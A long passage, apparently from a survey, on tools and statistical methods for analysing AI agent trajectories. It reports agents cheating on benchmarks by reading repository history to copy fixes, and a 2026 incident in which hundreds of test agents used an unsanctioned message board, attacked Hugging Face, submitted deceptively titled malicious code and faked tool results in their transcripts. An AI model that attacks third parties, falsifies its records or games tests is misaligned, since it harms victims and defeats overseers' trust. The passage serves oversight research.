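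The colours depend on a language model's verdicts, which can be wrong. If the orchestrator writes that it has found the price when the worker returned last year's price, the model may wrongly mark the milestone as reached. Yan and colleagues say they saw later verdicts correct earlier mistakes, but they give no error rate. They propose voting over several verdicts, which would reduce random errors but not errors the model makes every time. A developer could check 50 verdicts against the logs before relying on the colours.

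Fixed rules avoid the need for a language model but introduce other errors. TraceProbe takes milestones from the benchmark's official fix, such as the first time an agent reads or edits a file that the fix changes. In every combination of harness and model, at least 97.8% of runs read such a file, so that milestone hardly separates the runs. Another milestone is the first test or check that passes. Only 1.4% to 4.4% of runs reached it, although 64% to 78% solved their issue, so the rule probably misses most of the successful tests.

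### One graph for every run of a task

In *TraceGraph*, Nian, Chen and colleagues (2026) align runs without an orchestrator or hand-edited milestones. For each task, they pool the steps from all models' runs and link similar steps in one graph. They use the models' names only after the graph is complete, so any differences between models appear on a graph shared by all of them.

Each step becomes a set of keys, such as the tool, the type of command, the files it mentions and whether the output contains an error. The similarity of steps $i$ and $j$, with key sets $K_i$ and $K_j$, is

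$$\mathrm{sim}(i,j) = \frac{\sum_{k \in K_i \cap K_j} \mathrm{idf}(k)}{\sum_{k \in K_i \cup K_j} \mathrm{idf}(k)}$$

This is the total weight of the keys that both steps have, divided by the total weight of the keys that either has. Each key's weight is again its inverse document frequency, so rare keys count for more. Nian and colleagues don't give their formula, but the usual one is $\mathrm{idf}(k) = \ln(N/\mathrm{df}_k)$ for a key that $\mathrm{df}_k$ of the $N$ steps have. With 1,000 steps, a traceback (the report Python prints when a program crashes) that occurs in 10 steps has a weight of 4.61, while keys that occur in 200 and 500 steps have weights of 1.61 and 0.69.

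| Shared key | Keys that differ | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A traceback seen 10 times | One seen 500 times and one seen 200 times | 4.61 / 6.91 ≈ 0.67 |
| A key seen 500 times | Two different tracebacks, each seen 10 times | 0.69 / 9.90 ≈ 0.07 |

Without the weights, both pairs would score one third, because each shares one key out of three.

The published keys are coarser than this example suggests. They record that a traceback occurred but not its contents, so a file name is often the most distinctive key. Another key records whether a step falls in the early, middle or late third of its run. Step 12 is late in a run of 15 steps but early in a run of 60, so the same action can get different keys depending on how long the agent continued afterwards.

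The method then links two steps if each is among the other's six most similar steps. These links represent similarity, while the arrows in an action graph represent time.

Nian and colleagues divide the graph into blocks, which are groups of steps that stay connected if any one step is removed. A gate is a step whose removal would split the graph. Suppose steps A, B and C all resemble one another, as do C, D and E, and there are no other links. Then {A, B, C} and {C, D, E} are blocks, and C is the gate between them. A run becomes a path through the blocks, so two runs are in the same place when their steps fall in the same block, even if one gets there at step 12 and the other at step 40.

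### Productive regions, traps and repairs

Up to this point the method ignores whether runs succeeded. It then gives each block $b$ a smoothed success rate,

$$\hat\mu_b = \frac{\sum_{r \in R_b} y_r + \tfrac{1}{2}}{|R_b| + 1}$$

where $R_b$ is the set of runs that visited the block and $y_r$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Subtracting the task's average success rate gives the block's score, and the method spreads some of each score to neighbouring blocks. The top quarter of the positive scores mark productive regions, or cores, and the lowest quarter of the negative scores mark traps.

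Three events summarise each run: reaching a core (access), entering a trap (trap exposure), and reaching a core after a trap (repair). Nian and colleagues show all three on the Paginator issue. Gemini-2.5-Flash went directly through the graph, DeepSeek-R1 entered a trap and returned to a core, and Qwen3-Next moved back and forth between two blocks without leaving them.

To check whether the blocks group similar steps, two annotators from the team compared pairs of steps without knowing the models or outcomes. They judged 84.8% of pairs from the same block to be similar, compared with 40.2% of pairs from different blocks. The gap was 89 percentage points for SWE-bench but 25 for TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Some agreement was inevitable because the annotators were instructed to look at the tools, files and phases, which also determine the keys. The 40.2% suggests that the graph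 often puts similar work in separate blocks.

Of 100 gate crossings, 82 were labelled as at least a minor change of strategy or phase, about 4.6 times the rate for random consecutive steps. What counts as a change is debatable. In one published example, an agent reads one script and then another that calls it, and the annotator labelled this a clear change of phase. In another, an agent reads unrelated parts of a file about cryptography in two steps, and the annotator labelled the steps similar.

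The names "core" and "trap" are stronger than the annotations justify. The annotators saw productive progress in 34% of 50 core blocks and 16% of 50 trap blocks, and they classed 36% of the trap blocks as exploration. A trap is therefore a region that failed runs tend to visit, and an agent there may be acting sensibly on a hard task.

### What the regions can say about benchmarks

Nian and colleagues applied the method to 7,329 runs by five models on 427 tasks, with up to about four runs per model and task. The table shows how much more common each event was in successful runs than in failed ones, as a difference between two shares. MCPBench has graded scores, so its runs can count as partial successes. "Unclear" means the 95% interval includes zero.

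| Benchmark | Access | Trap exposure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPBench (using tools from several services) | +0.216 | −0.166 | +0.020, unclear |
| Search (answering questions from the web) | +0.468 | +0.014, unclear | +0.029 |
| SWE-bench (fixing software issues) | +0.769 | +0.065, unclear | +0.111 |
| τ²-bench (using APIs under a set of policies) | +0.519 | −0.401 | +0.032, unclear |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +0.689 | −0.124 | +0.006, unclear |

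They conclude that agents do well on τ²-bench by avoiding traps and on SWE-bench by recovering from them. This makes sense, since an agent can undo a bad file edit more easily than a wrong change to a customer's booking.

The table describes the outcomes using regions that were themselves determined by those outcomes. A block visited only once gets a smoothed rate of 0.75 if that run succeeded and 0.25 if it failed. If 20 runs attempt a task, half of them succeed by luck, and each run has one block that no other run visits, then the private blocks of the ten successful runs all become cores, ignoring the spreading. Every successful run then has access and no failed run does, so the difference is +1, the highest possible value, even though the blocks played no part in the success.

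Repair has the same problem, because a run can repair only by reaching a core. Suppose 30% of both successful and failed runs enter a trap, while 90% of successful runs and 13% of failed ones reach a core. If half of the runs that do both enter the trap first, repair occurs in 13.5% of successful runs and 2% of failed ones. The difference is about 0.12, close to the value for SWE-bench, even though entering a trap is unrelated to success in this example. The trap differences are harder to explain away by comparing benchmarks, because a block that only failed runs visit becomes a trap in the same way on each benchmark. But benchmarks on which runs share fewer blocks would show stronger effects.

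The published smoothing also has the flaw of pulling every block towards 0.5, however hard the task is. If only 10% of runs succeed, a block visited only by one failed run still gets 0.25, which is above the task's average. If every run fails, all the blocks have positive scores, so the task has cores but no traps, and the reverse happens if every run succeeds. Pulling each block towards the task's success rate would fix this.

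Nian and colleagues state that the regions describe past runs and are not blind predictors of success. They don't report testing regions drawn from one set of runs against the outcomes of another. Almost all the signs in the table stayed the same when they varied the method's settings, but every setting uses the same outcomes both to draw the regions and to test them. A separate collection of TerminalBench runs gave the same pattern. If its regions came from its own outcomes, as seems likely, this shows that the procedure is repeatable but not that the regions are real. A better check would leave out one run at a time, draw the regions from the rest, and see whether the left-out runs that succeeded still reach a core more often than those that failed.

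*Divergent Paths* (2026) reports this kind of check for a different representation. Simple classifiers trained on a few runs of one task predicted the outcomes of other runs of that task with an AUC of up to 0.95, so successful and failed runs of a task can differ in a repeatable way. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how well outcomes can still be predicted when the successful and failed runs come from the same model as well as the same task. This matters for TraceGraph, which pools runs from five models, because a block that only the strongest model visits will look productive even if any other model would fail there.

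### Acting on a trap

The most demanding test of the traps used three newer models on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. A detector compared each new step with steps from past traps. It fired if the agent was about to edit a file or submit, and the step was both similar enough to a past trap and more similar to it than to states outside the traps. When it fired, Nian and colleagues copied the agent's workspace and conversation and continued from that point with no change, at a higher temperature, or with a note to reread the evidence and make one small change.

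| Model | Times the detector fired | Resolved, no change | Resolved, higher temperature | Resolved, note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 214 | 29.4% | 30.8% | 34.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 196 | 48.0% | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 206 | 44.7% | 48.1% | 45.6% |
| All three | 616 | 40.4% | 43.5% | 42.9% |

With the higher temperature, 19 more of the 616 cases were resolved, a gain of 3.1 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.9, p = 0.016). The p-value comes from a one-sided test for improvement, and a two-sided one would be about twice as large. The gain from the note was less certain (p = 0.064). On the 96 issues where the detector fired for all three models, the higher temperature raised the resolution rate from 41.0% to 44.8%, but these cases are part of the 616, so they don't independently confirm the result.

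Copying the state is a good design because it removes all variation before the copy. But what happens afterwards is still random, and the trial used a single seed, so a repeat could give a noticeably different gain.

The trial also doesn't show that the traps mattered, because it has no continuations from steps the detector didn't flag. A higher temperature might help at any step. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, without a detector, resolved 31.4% of issues at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Applying the same changes at random editing steps would show whether the detector adds anything.

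The note could also do harm. On one Django issue, GLM-5.1 resolved the task both in the unchanged setup and at the higher temperature. With the note, it focused on the one visible example, and its patch broke three tests that had passed before.

### Whether there is one point of divergence

InconLens and TraceGraph would often place the split between two runs at different points. If one run finds a share price by web search and another finds the same price with a script, both reach the same milestone in InconLens, but TraceGraph would probably put them in different blocks because they use different tools. Two agents reading the same file may share a block in TraceGraph even though only one has found the bug. InconLens's milestones are better for comparing a few runs of a task with clear intermediate results. TraceGraph is better for larger collections, because it needs no editing for each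 task and its success rates are unreliable with only a few runs.

Some runs may not diverge at a single point. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared successful and failed runs in 488 sets, each from one model on one task, by measuring how closely each run followed a standard solution path. The two groups didn't differ significantly 10%, 25% or 50% of the way through, but they did at 75% (p = 0.043). The paper concludes that failure builds up gradually and isn't caused by early branching.

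The result is a good reason not to search every failed run for one fatal step, but it doesn't rule out early mistakes. An agent can misread a file at the start and follow the usual path for a while before the error makes it diverge, and the measure would detect only the later divergence.

Anyone who knows how two runs ended can easily mistake a harmless difference for the cause of failure. *SWE-Trail* (2026) describes a way to limit this hindsight bias. A language model first compares a resolved run with an unresolved one and looks for the earliest lasting difference that affects the outcome. It may find none. In a second stage, a model receives only what came before that point and each run's next action, without the results or the runs' identities. If the failed run's action looks just as reasonable without that information, the supposed mistake may have been bad luck.

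Restarting the agent is a stronger test. A researcher can copy the state just before the suspected divergence, as Nian and colleagues did, then make the agent take each of the two actions and let it finish many times after each. If 14 of 20 restarts succeed after one action and 5 of 20 after the other, the choice probably mattered. If the rates are about equal, the cause lies elsewhere, even if the two runs separate clearly on the diagram.

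## Moving between plots, transcripts and language model readers

In the portfolio case, the flow diagram showed where the runs got stuck, but the developer found the reason, a reCAPTCHA test, in the logs. Most investigations need both a plot and the logs, so tools are designed to make it quicker to get from a plot to the log entries behind it. Another approach is to skip the plot and have a language model read every log.

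### From a dot, word or band to the log

In a linked view, selecting part of a plot filters the list of runs, and choosing a run opens its log. In AgentDiagnose, users can select a box around dots or a phrase in a word cloud, and in InconLens they can select a band in a flow diagram. In Hodoscope, clicking a dot opens a panel with the run, the turn number, the two-line summary, the density difference and the original text of the call.

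Serious tools link each point to its raw call because several steps produce the plot, and any of them can go wrong. Suppose a dot lies in a red cluster of test edits. The agent may have edited a test, the summariser may have misdescribed a harmless call, or t-SNE may have put an unrelated call there. All three look the same on the plot, but reading the raw call usually shows within seconds which one happened. Without the link, the user would have to find that call among thousands, and would probably just trust the plot.

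Readers can also go from the text to the plot. Hodoscope has a keyword search that highlights the dot for every action containing a phrase such as `git log`. If the matches are scattered over the plot, counting the dots in one cluster would miss many of them. The search only works for behaviour with recognisable text.

### Comparing whole experiments in SeaView

SeaView links tasks to their trajectories. A developer uploads a baseline experiment and a second one with a change, such as a different model, tool or setting. *SeaView* describes a view that lists the issues only the new version resolved (gains) and those only the baseline resolved (regressions). The developer can select an issue to compare the two trajectories or the two patches.

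Comparing results task by task can reveal changes that the success rate doesn't show. An agent that goes from 40 to 42 successes on 100 tasks may have solved 30 tasks it previously failed and failed 28 it previously solved.

Two runs of an unchanged agent also produce gains and regressions. If the agent solves a task with probability $p$, the two runs have different outcomes with probability $2p(1-p)$. On 100 tasks with $p = 0.5$, that means about 25 gains and 25 regressions by chance. Comparing two runs of the baseline first would show how many gains and regressions appear when nothing has changed.

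Another view, Experiment Health, separates runs that failed for technical reasons, such as losing the connection to the model or exceeding the turn limit. It makes sense to check this view first, because a crashed server would otherwise look like a regression. SeaView covers only completed experiments, and its developers say its side-by-side comparison of trajectories needs improvement.

### Abandoned directions in Atlas

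Atlas, by Suh and colleagues, is for someone who returns to a single research run after hours away and wants to know what the agent decided. It shows the run as a tree, with the research goal at the root and one node per turn. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, with a recorded reason for each one ruled out. Clicking a node opens a card that explains how the step was meant to serve the goal and lists what it produced.

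The 28 runs in the study lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items each, such as papers, hypotheses and findings. In an average run, the agent took 15.9 turns, deferred 22.2 options and ruled out 6.2.

Suh and colleagues illustrate the tool with an invented researcher who asks why models that look up documents still fail at reasoning over long texts. The researcher notices a small cluster of papers on multi-step reasoning. The tree shows that the agent dropped this direction because it considered the question underspecified, so the cluster's size reflects the agent's choice and may not reflect the literature.

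A plain log of the same run also contains the abandoned directions, but participants in the study found them hard to see there. Suh and colleagues argue that asking the agent follow-up questions only partly solves this, because it helps when researchers already know what they want to retrieve. A researcher who doesn't know that the agent dropped a direction is unlikely to ask about it.

The tree is much less useful for choices that the agent never presented as choices. One of the researchers interviewed discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another found that a single wrong if-statement had invalidated an experiment. In both cases, there may have been no rejected alternative to draw as a branch. The agent also writes the recorded reasons itself, so, like any reasoning text, they may not faithfully reflect why it made a choice.

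### Docent, from search to analysis programs

Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, has a language model read the runs. In its original workflow, the user writes a rubric describing the behaviour to look for, and a language model judge applies it to each run. The judge can cite passages, which become links to the transcript. A second stage clusters the results. For example, a user could filter for failed runs, search them for problems with the environment and see which were most common.

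When Transluce launched Docent in 2025, it reported using the tool to find a fault in InterCode, a benchmark used to assess cyber risk. Agents were calling software packages that weren't installed. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. This is good evidence that reading transcripts can uncover faults in a test's setup. But a missing package produces an explicit error message, so it's hard to judge from this result how well Docent finds subtler problems.

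Transluce no longer recommends search and clustering as a main workflow. Users now ask a coding agent to write an Analysis Plan, which is a Python script made of database queries and reading steps. Each row that a query returns becomes one call to a language model. Here is a plan for investigating failed attempts to open files, based on the examples in the documentation:

| Step | What happens | Language model calls |
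|---|---|---|
| 1. Query | Select 100 transcripts | 0 |
| 2. Reading | Ask of each transcript whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why | 100 |
| 3. Query | Collect the 100 answers in one row | 0 |
| 4. Reading | Group the answers by cause | 1 |

Searching and clustering are now steps in a program that the user can rearrange. A query can select tasks on which one model did worse than another, and a reading step can then compare a successful run with a failed one. Transluce used this approach to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench. Unchanged steps reuse their saved results, so a follow-up question requires new calls only for steps that were added or changed.

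The grouping in step 4 depends entirely on the answers from step 2, so the final call can't recover a failure that the judge overlooked. The group sizes are also doubtful, because a single call has to sort 100 answers. A safer method is to take the group names, have a further reading step assign one to each transcript, and count the labels with a query. The query also needs checking, since a filter that accidentally excludes the interesting runs will make the results look better than they are.

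### Scanners and populations of runs

Inspect Scout is an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built with Meridian Labs. Users write scanners that use a language model or text patterns to search transcripts for predefined issues. According to Zhong and colleagues, these issues include misconfigured environments and signs that a model has detected that it is being tested.

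The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has used transcript analysis to find and fix cases of cheating in its own evaluations. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* summarises a process it helped develop with AISI and other evaluators. Evaluators first prepare the log data, then design, validate and revise a scanner in a loop. The post gives no accuracy figures or counts of cheating.

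Validation matters because most flagged runs can be honest even when the scanner is good. The best judge in Zhong and colleagues' test caught 86% of cheating runs and flagged 5% of honest ones. If 10 of 1,000 runs involved cheating, that judge would flag about 9 of them and about 50 honest runs, so only about 15% of the flagged runs would involve cheating. A person still has to open the flagged runs, so links to the log are as useful here as in a plot.

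A 2026 guide from OpenAI combines readers with plots. Its example is a simulated company in which specialist agents handle orders for electric cars. The workflow has five steps:

1. Collect many runs.
2. Grade each run, for example on whether the agents followed policy and asked for review when they should have.
3. Reduce each run to a short document.
4. Look for patterns that recur across the documents.
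5. Pick one pattern with a large impact and find where in the system a person should look.

The second step might show that one order went ahead even though the supply agent had missed a shortage. The fourth step could show that this happens repeatedly in orders with substituted parts, which isn't obvious from a list of individual grades. The code then provides a scatter plot and a heat map of the patterns, and a timeline for a single run.

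The runs are synthetic, so the guide demonstrates the method but isn't evidence that the method finds real faults. Its defaults also favour common problems. The minimum cluster size is 24 runs, so a serious fault in five runs wouldn't get its own cluster. The analysis also omits runs that crash before the system saves a trace, although these may need the most attention.

### Whether the question has to come first

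A language model reader has to be given a question, while a person looking at a plot may think of one after seeing an unexpected cluster. Zhong and colleagues base much of their case for plots on the agent that used `git log` to look up the official fix. Claude Opus 4.6 called this action routine until they described the exploit. They suggest that Claude may not have encountered this exploit in training.

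This is a real weakness of readers, but the experiment was small. It used a single action, and many human programmers would also call `git log` routine if they saw nothing else. A reader with the whole trajectory could have seen the agent copy the fix afterwards. Zhong and colleagues also don't report showing the informed judge an innocent use of `git log`, which it might have flagged as well.

Newer models may, however, find such cases from an open-ended question. Zhong and colleagues say they don't expect judges to stay unreliable forever. The judge that caught 86% of cheating runs had little guidance on what counted as cheating, although its prompt did rule out changes to tests, one of the main ways to cheat on that benchmark. Transluce advises users who don't know what they are looking for to start with a general rubric such as "cases of cheating" and refine it after seeing the first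 results.

Language model readers have an advantage over plots when the evidence is spread over a run. If an agent looks at the history, copies a function and then claims to have written it, a plot of actions may show only three ordinary-looking dots, while a model that reads the run in order can connect them. Plots are better for noticing unusual behaviour that occurs in 80 runs of one model and hardly ever in runs of the others, since a reader that sees one run at a time has nothing to compare it with.

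### Investigating 1,200 agents after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and about 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

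They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. A person would need roughly 50 hours to read one million tokens, so they could read only selected parts themselves. They spent about $400,000 on API credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts for them.

**Choosing the transcripts.** The first set of about 285 transcripts came from searches for signs of the intrusion. To see what the set lacked, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI's larger check suggested that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, so a plot of the set could have been badly unrepresentative.

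OpenAI then ran a simple text search for the board's location and supplied 1,196 transcripts that it found this way, some of which were already in the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the likely agent behind another six. They conclude that the agents in the final set wrote well over 95% of the messages. This is plausible, although the 95% confidence interval for 99 matches out of 100 starts at about 94.6%.

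**Searching them.** GPT-5.6 Sol went through all the transcripts twelve times, each time looking for a different behaviour. It listed relevant entries with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote reports. The yields varied a lot:

| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Taking part in the attack | About 700 agents |
| Tampering with the agent's own transcript | At least 96 transcripts with faked tool results |
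| Trying to alert humans | 10 hits, of which 3 to 6 were real, and none went beyond considering it |
| Manipulating reasoning texts to fool the scorer | No evidence |
| Large joint projects | The investigators had no time to read much of the analysis |

The wording of a search greatly affected its results. The investigators estimate that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%.

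Text patterns sorted the messages into types such as questions, replies and pieces of files, and a language model sorted them by project. The resulting charts show the number of messages per hour in each category. A separate timeline gives each agent a row that changes colour when the agent first reads the board, first writes to it and joins the attack. It shows that once the attack was under way, new agents joined very quickly. In the web version, Wijk and colleagues let users search for an agent, highlight its row and zoom in. The public can't go from there to the full transcripts, and OpenAI limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning.

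The times on these charts are estimates, because the transcripts had no timestamps for single actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent saw the current time and spaced the entries between those moments evenly. For example, if an agent saw 12:00 at entry 100 and 13:00 at entry 160, the method puts entry 130 at 12:30. But if entry 110 was a command that ran for 50 minutes, the true time of entry 130 was about 12:55. The investigators checked the estimates and found them quite accurate in most cases.

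### What the investigators couldn't read or verify

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, far more than Wijk and colleagues could check. The researchers read many messages and selected passages themselves, but say they had to defer substantially to the agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The summaries could also be too charitable. One described an agent submitting malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding title, but did not make clear that this was deceptive.

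GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident that they would have noticed any. They think a human with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but that they couldn't have done the investigation in the time available without it.

Their experience only modestly supports the hope for open-ended questions. They asked one agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims didn't hold up, although it found some interesting conflicts between agents. An early search for deception missed the faked tool results. The investigators came across some during follow-up work, and only then ran the dedicated search that found the 96 transcripts. Even that search missed a case they knew about, by the agent that had started the board. This resembles the `git log` case,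 with a newer model and far more text.

The faked results are also a problem for linked views. In those 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, some recorded results didn't come from the recorded commands, so someone who clicked through to the raw log would have read something false. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more careful fakes would have been harder to spot. Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Because the message board was a separate record, the investigators could find messages on it that the transcripts didn't show being written.

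## Testing patterns seen in plots, and studies of users

Reading the logs behind a cluster shows whether the actions match what the plot suggests, but not whether the pattern would recur in new runs. Chance alone produces some red patches, wide bands and large words. A statistical test can estimate how often chance would produce a pattern that strong, as long as it treats each run, rather than each step, as a separate observation.

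### Shuffling whole runs

The steps of a run depend on one another. For example, an agent that found an answer in the project's history will probably look there again. A cluster of 79 actions, like the one Hodoscope found on SWE-bench, is therefore much better evidence of a habit if it comes from 60 runs than if it comes from 5, but it looks the same on a plot either way.

A permutation test can take this into account. Suppose agents A and B have 100 runs each, and every action in a cluster of 79 belongs to A. If the two agents really behave alike, their labels are arbitrary, so the analyst can shuffle the labels among the 200 runs and see how often A still gets the entire cluster:

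| Runs that contain the 79 actions | Chance that A gets all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.0% |
| 60 | Practically zero |

If both agents took equally many actions, shuffling the labels of individual actions would give a probability of about $10^{-24}$ in every row. An analyst who did this would mistake a single looping run for overwhelming evidence. Even the 3% for five runs is too low, because a cluster that belonged entirely to B would have been just as interesting. Counting both possibilities doubles it to 6%.

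There are usually too many arrangements to go through, so the analyst tries a random selection of $M$ shuffles and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with } T^* \ge T}{M + 1}$$

where $T$ is the difference between the real groups and $T^*$ is the same difference after a shuffle. If 12 of 999 shuffles reach the real difference, $p$ is 0.013. A good choice for $T$ is the difference between the shares of each agent's runs that contain the behaviour, since one long loop can't dominate it.

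When tasks differ, a permutation test should shuffle agent labels only among runs of the same task. Suppose every agent reads the project's history on one issue, because the issue requires finding when a bug first appeared, and no agent reads it on another. Agent A attempted the first issue eight times and the second twice, and agent B did the reverse. A therefore read the history in eight of its ten runs, and B in two. Shuffling across all 20 runs gives $p \approx 0.01$, although the agents behave identically on each issue. Shuffling within each issue gives $p = 1$, because every arrangement assigns A eight runs in which the history was read.

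These calculations assume that the analyst chose the behaviour before looking at the data. An analyst who scans a whole plot and tests the reddest patch has in effect tested every patch, and some patch will be the reddest even if the differences are due to chance. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) calls this a post hoc fallacy. Its example is an analyst who notices two clusters and "confirms" them with a test for a difference between the two.

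An analyst can test a density difference by shuffling the group labels many times, recolouring the whole plot after each shuffle and recording the highest value anywhere on it. A red patch in the real plot is convincing if its value exceeds the highest value in at least 95% of the shuffles. Hodoscope balances the group sizes by copying dots, which makes the layout depend on the labels. The analyst would therefore have to repeat the projection after every shuffle, or project once without the copies and keep the dots where they are.

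### Hiding the real plot in a line-up

Some patterns, such as an odd shape in a flow diagram, are easier to see than to measure. Buja and colleagues proposed a test for such patterns, modelled on the police line-up. The analyst makes 19 plots from shuffled data, hides the real plot among them and asks someone who hasn't seen it which of the 20 looks most different. If the real data has no more structure than the shuffled data, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot. The viewer may respond to any feature, so the analyst doesn't have to list the possible discoveries in advance.

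*The Landscape of College-level Data Visualization Courses* (2024) gives the example of a map of US states coloured by some value. Shuffling the values among the states 24 times gives 24 maps without any regional pattern. If a viewer picks the real map out of the 25, then $p = 1/25 = 0.04$, which is evidence that neighbouring states have similar values.

More observers make the test stronger. If $K$ people choose independently from 20 plots, the probability that at least $x$ of them pick the real one by luck is

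$$P(X \ge x) = \sum_{j=x}^{K} \binom{K}{j} \left(\frac{1}{20}\right)^j \left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{K-j}$$

The probability that two out of three colleagues would pick the real plot by chance is 0.7%. With many observers, a result can be unlikely to arise by chance even if only a minority pick the real plot. In *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 10 of 68 observers (15%) picked the real plot from a line-up, which by this formula would happen by chance 0.2% of the time. The true figure may be higher, because people who look at the same 20 plots tend to notice the same oddities.

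*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) stresses that the analyst must decide beforehand how to generate the shuffled data. For trajectory plots, the choice depends on the pattern:

| Pattern | What to shuffle |
|---|---|
| A red patch for one agent on an embedding plot | Agent labels, among whole runs of the same task |
| A phrase that is larger in the cloud for failed runs | Outcomes, among runs of the same agent and task |
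| A wide band from "read first" in the diagram for resolved runs | Outcomes, among runs of the same agent and task |
| Tests that closely follow edits on a timeline | The order of steps within each run |

The tests in the two rows about outcomes require repeated runs with mixed results. Liu and colleagues' 4,000 Graphectory runs include only one attempt per agent and issue, so there would be nothing to shuffle. The test in the last row is too easy to pass. An agent has to find a file before it can edit it, so a random order will differ from the real one whether or not the agent tests its edits promptly. Shuffling only the steps after the first edit would be fairer.

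An uncoloured cluster has no labels to shuffle, and any artificial cloud of points used for comparison may differ from real embeddings in ways unrelated to clusters. *EVM* (2023) calls creating suitable null plots (plots of data without the suspected pattern) a non-trivial challenge.

All 20 plots must look alike in every other respect. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) points out that giving the real data its own colour defeats the purpose, because the viewer can find it without seeing any pattern. Cluster names or a different colour scale could also give the real plot away. In a Hodoscope line-up, the same shade of red should mean the same density difference in every panel.

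*EVM* also considers the need for impartial observers impractical. Analysts have usually studied the real plot for a long time before they wonder whether to trust it, so they are no longer impartial. A colleague who knows nothing about the project could look at 20 small plots in a minute or two instead, so the problem seems manageable for a finding that someone plans to publish. It is more serious for the dozens of small impressions that an analyst forms along the way.

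If the colleague picks the wrong plot, that isn't good evidence that the pattern is absent. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis* (2021) notes that the result also depends on the viewer's visual acuity and on the design of the plot. The colleague could fail to pick out the real plot in a line-up of flow diagrams, but succeed with timelines of the same runs.

Buja and colleagues also suggest a simpler exercise, the Rorschach protocol, in which the analyst looks at a series of null plots before seeing the real one. This produces no p-value, but it shows the analyst how much structure can appear by chance. Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010), in *Graphical inference for infovis*, present it as a way for analysts to calibrate themselves. A trajectory tool could support this with little more than a button that shuffles the labels.

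### New runs and raw counts

Both tests reuse the runs in which the analyst found the pattern. A cleaner method is to set some runs aside before exploring, write down the suspected pattern, and check it once on the runs nobody has looked at. If the claim is meant to cover new tasks, the analyst should set aside whole tasks. Otherwise a quirk of one repository will appear in both sets of runs and look like a general pattern.

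The second set has to be large enough to show rare behaviours. If 2% of an agent's runs contain a behaviour, there is a 13% chance that 100 new runs will contain no examples of it. Splitting an existing collection makes rare clusters harder to see during exploration, so it's better to generate new runs if the budget allows. For Commit0, OpenHands removed the repository history before running the models again, which tested the suspected cause as well as the pattern.

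An analyst should check a pattern seen in a plot against the raw logs, because a second plot would repeat any errors in the summaries, labels or projection. The analyst writes a rule, such as "the run contains a command that prints earlier versions of the code", and counts the runs that match. The rule will misclassify some runs, so someone should read a sample of both matching and non-matching runs, preferably without knowing which agent produced them.

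The sample of runs that don't match the rule is easy to neglect. Suppose 900 runs don't match, and a reader checks 50 of them and finds the behaviour in one. The best estimate is that the rule missed 18 runs, but the 95% interval is about 1 to 95. If the rule found only 40 runs, it could have missed most of the runs that show the behaviour.

### Tests of trajectory tools with users

A statistical test can check a single pattern, but only experiments with users can show whether a tool generally helps people understand agents. The few such experiments that exist are small.

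Jyu and colleagues compared Graphectory Viewer with SWE-agent's command-line viewer. Five people, with backgrounds from basic computer science to professional software development, searched sets of 25 runs for one that contained:

- a command repeated at least 20 times
- a thought that continued across consecutive steps
- at least two loops, each repeating the same command at least three times
- a thought longer than 700 characters, other than at submission
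- an observation longer than 20,000 characters

Participants had ten minutes with each viewer to complete all five searches. With the command-line viewer, they gave 2 correct answers out of 25 (8%), and nobody finished in time. With Graphectory Viewer, they gave 21 correct answers (84%), and three people finished, taking about five to eight minutes.

The improvement is too large to dismiss. Judging from the totals, at least four of the five people did better with the graph. But everyone used the command-line viewer first, so they already knew the questions when they used the graph. Jyu and colleagues alternated the two sets of runs, which prevents an easier set from favouring one viewer but doesn't remove the effect of practice.

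The searches also suit the tool, because the graph's loops and arrowhead sizes show several answers at a glance. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A short script could find the answers to four of the five questions in seconds, so the command-line viewer is a weak baseline. None of the searches required the flow diagram, a comparison between agents or an explanation of why a run failed.

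Yan and colleagues evaluated InconLens with five experienced developers and researchers who had not helped design it. In sessions of about 70 minutes, the participants explored the portfolio case with each of the tool's views. Their tasks included using one view to see where the runs differed. The paper doesn't report how many participants found the reCAPTCHA problem. Afterwards, the participants filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which asks how demanding a task felt. On a scale from 1 to 7, mental demand averaged 2.8 and frustration 2.2.

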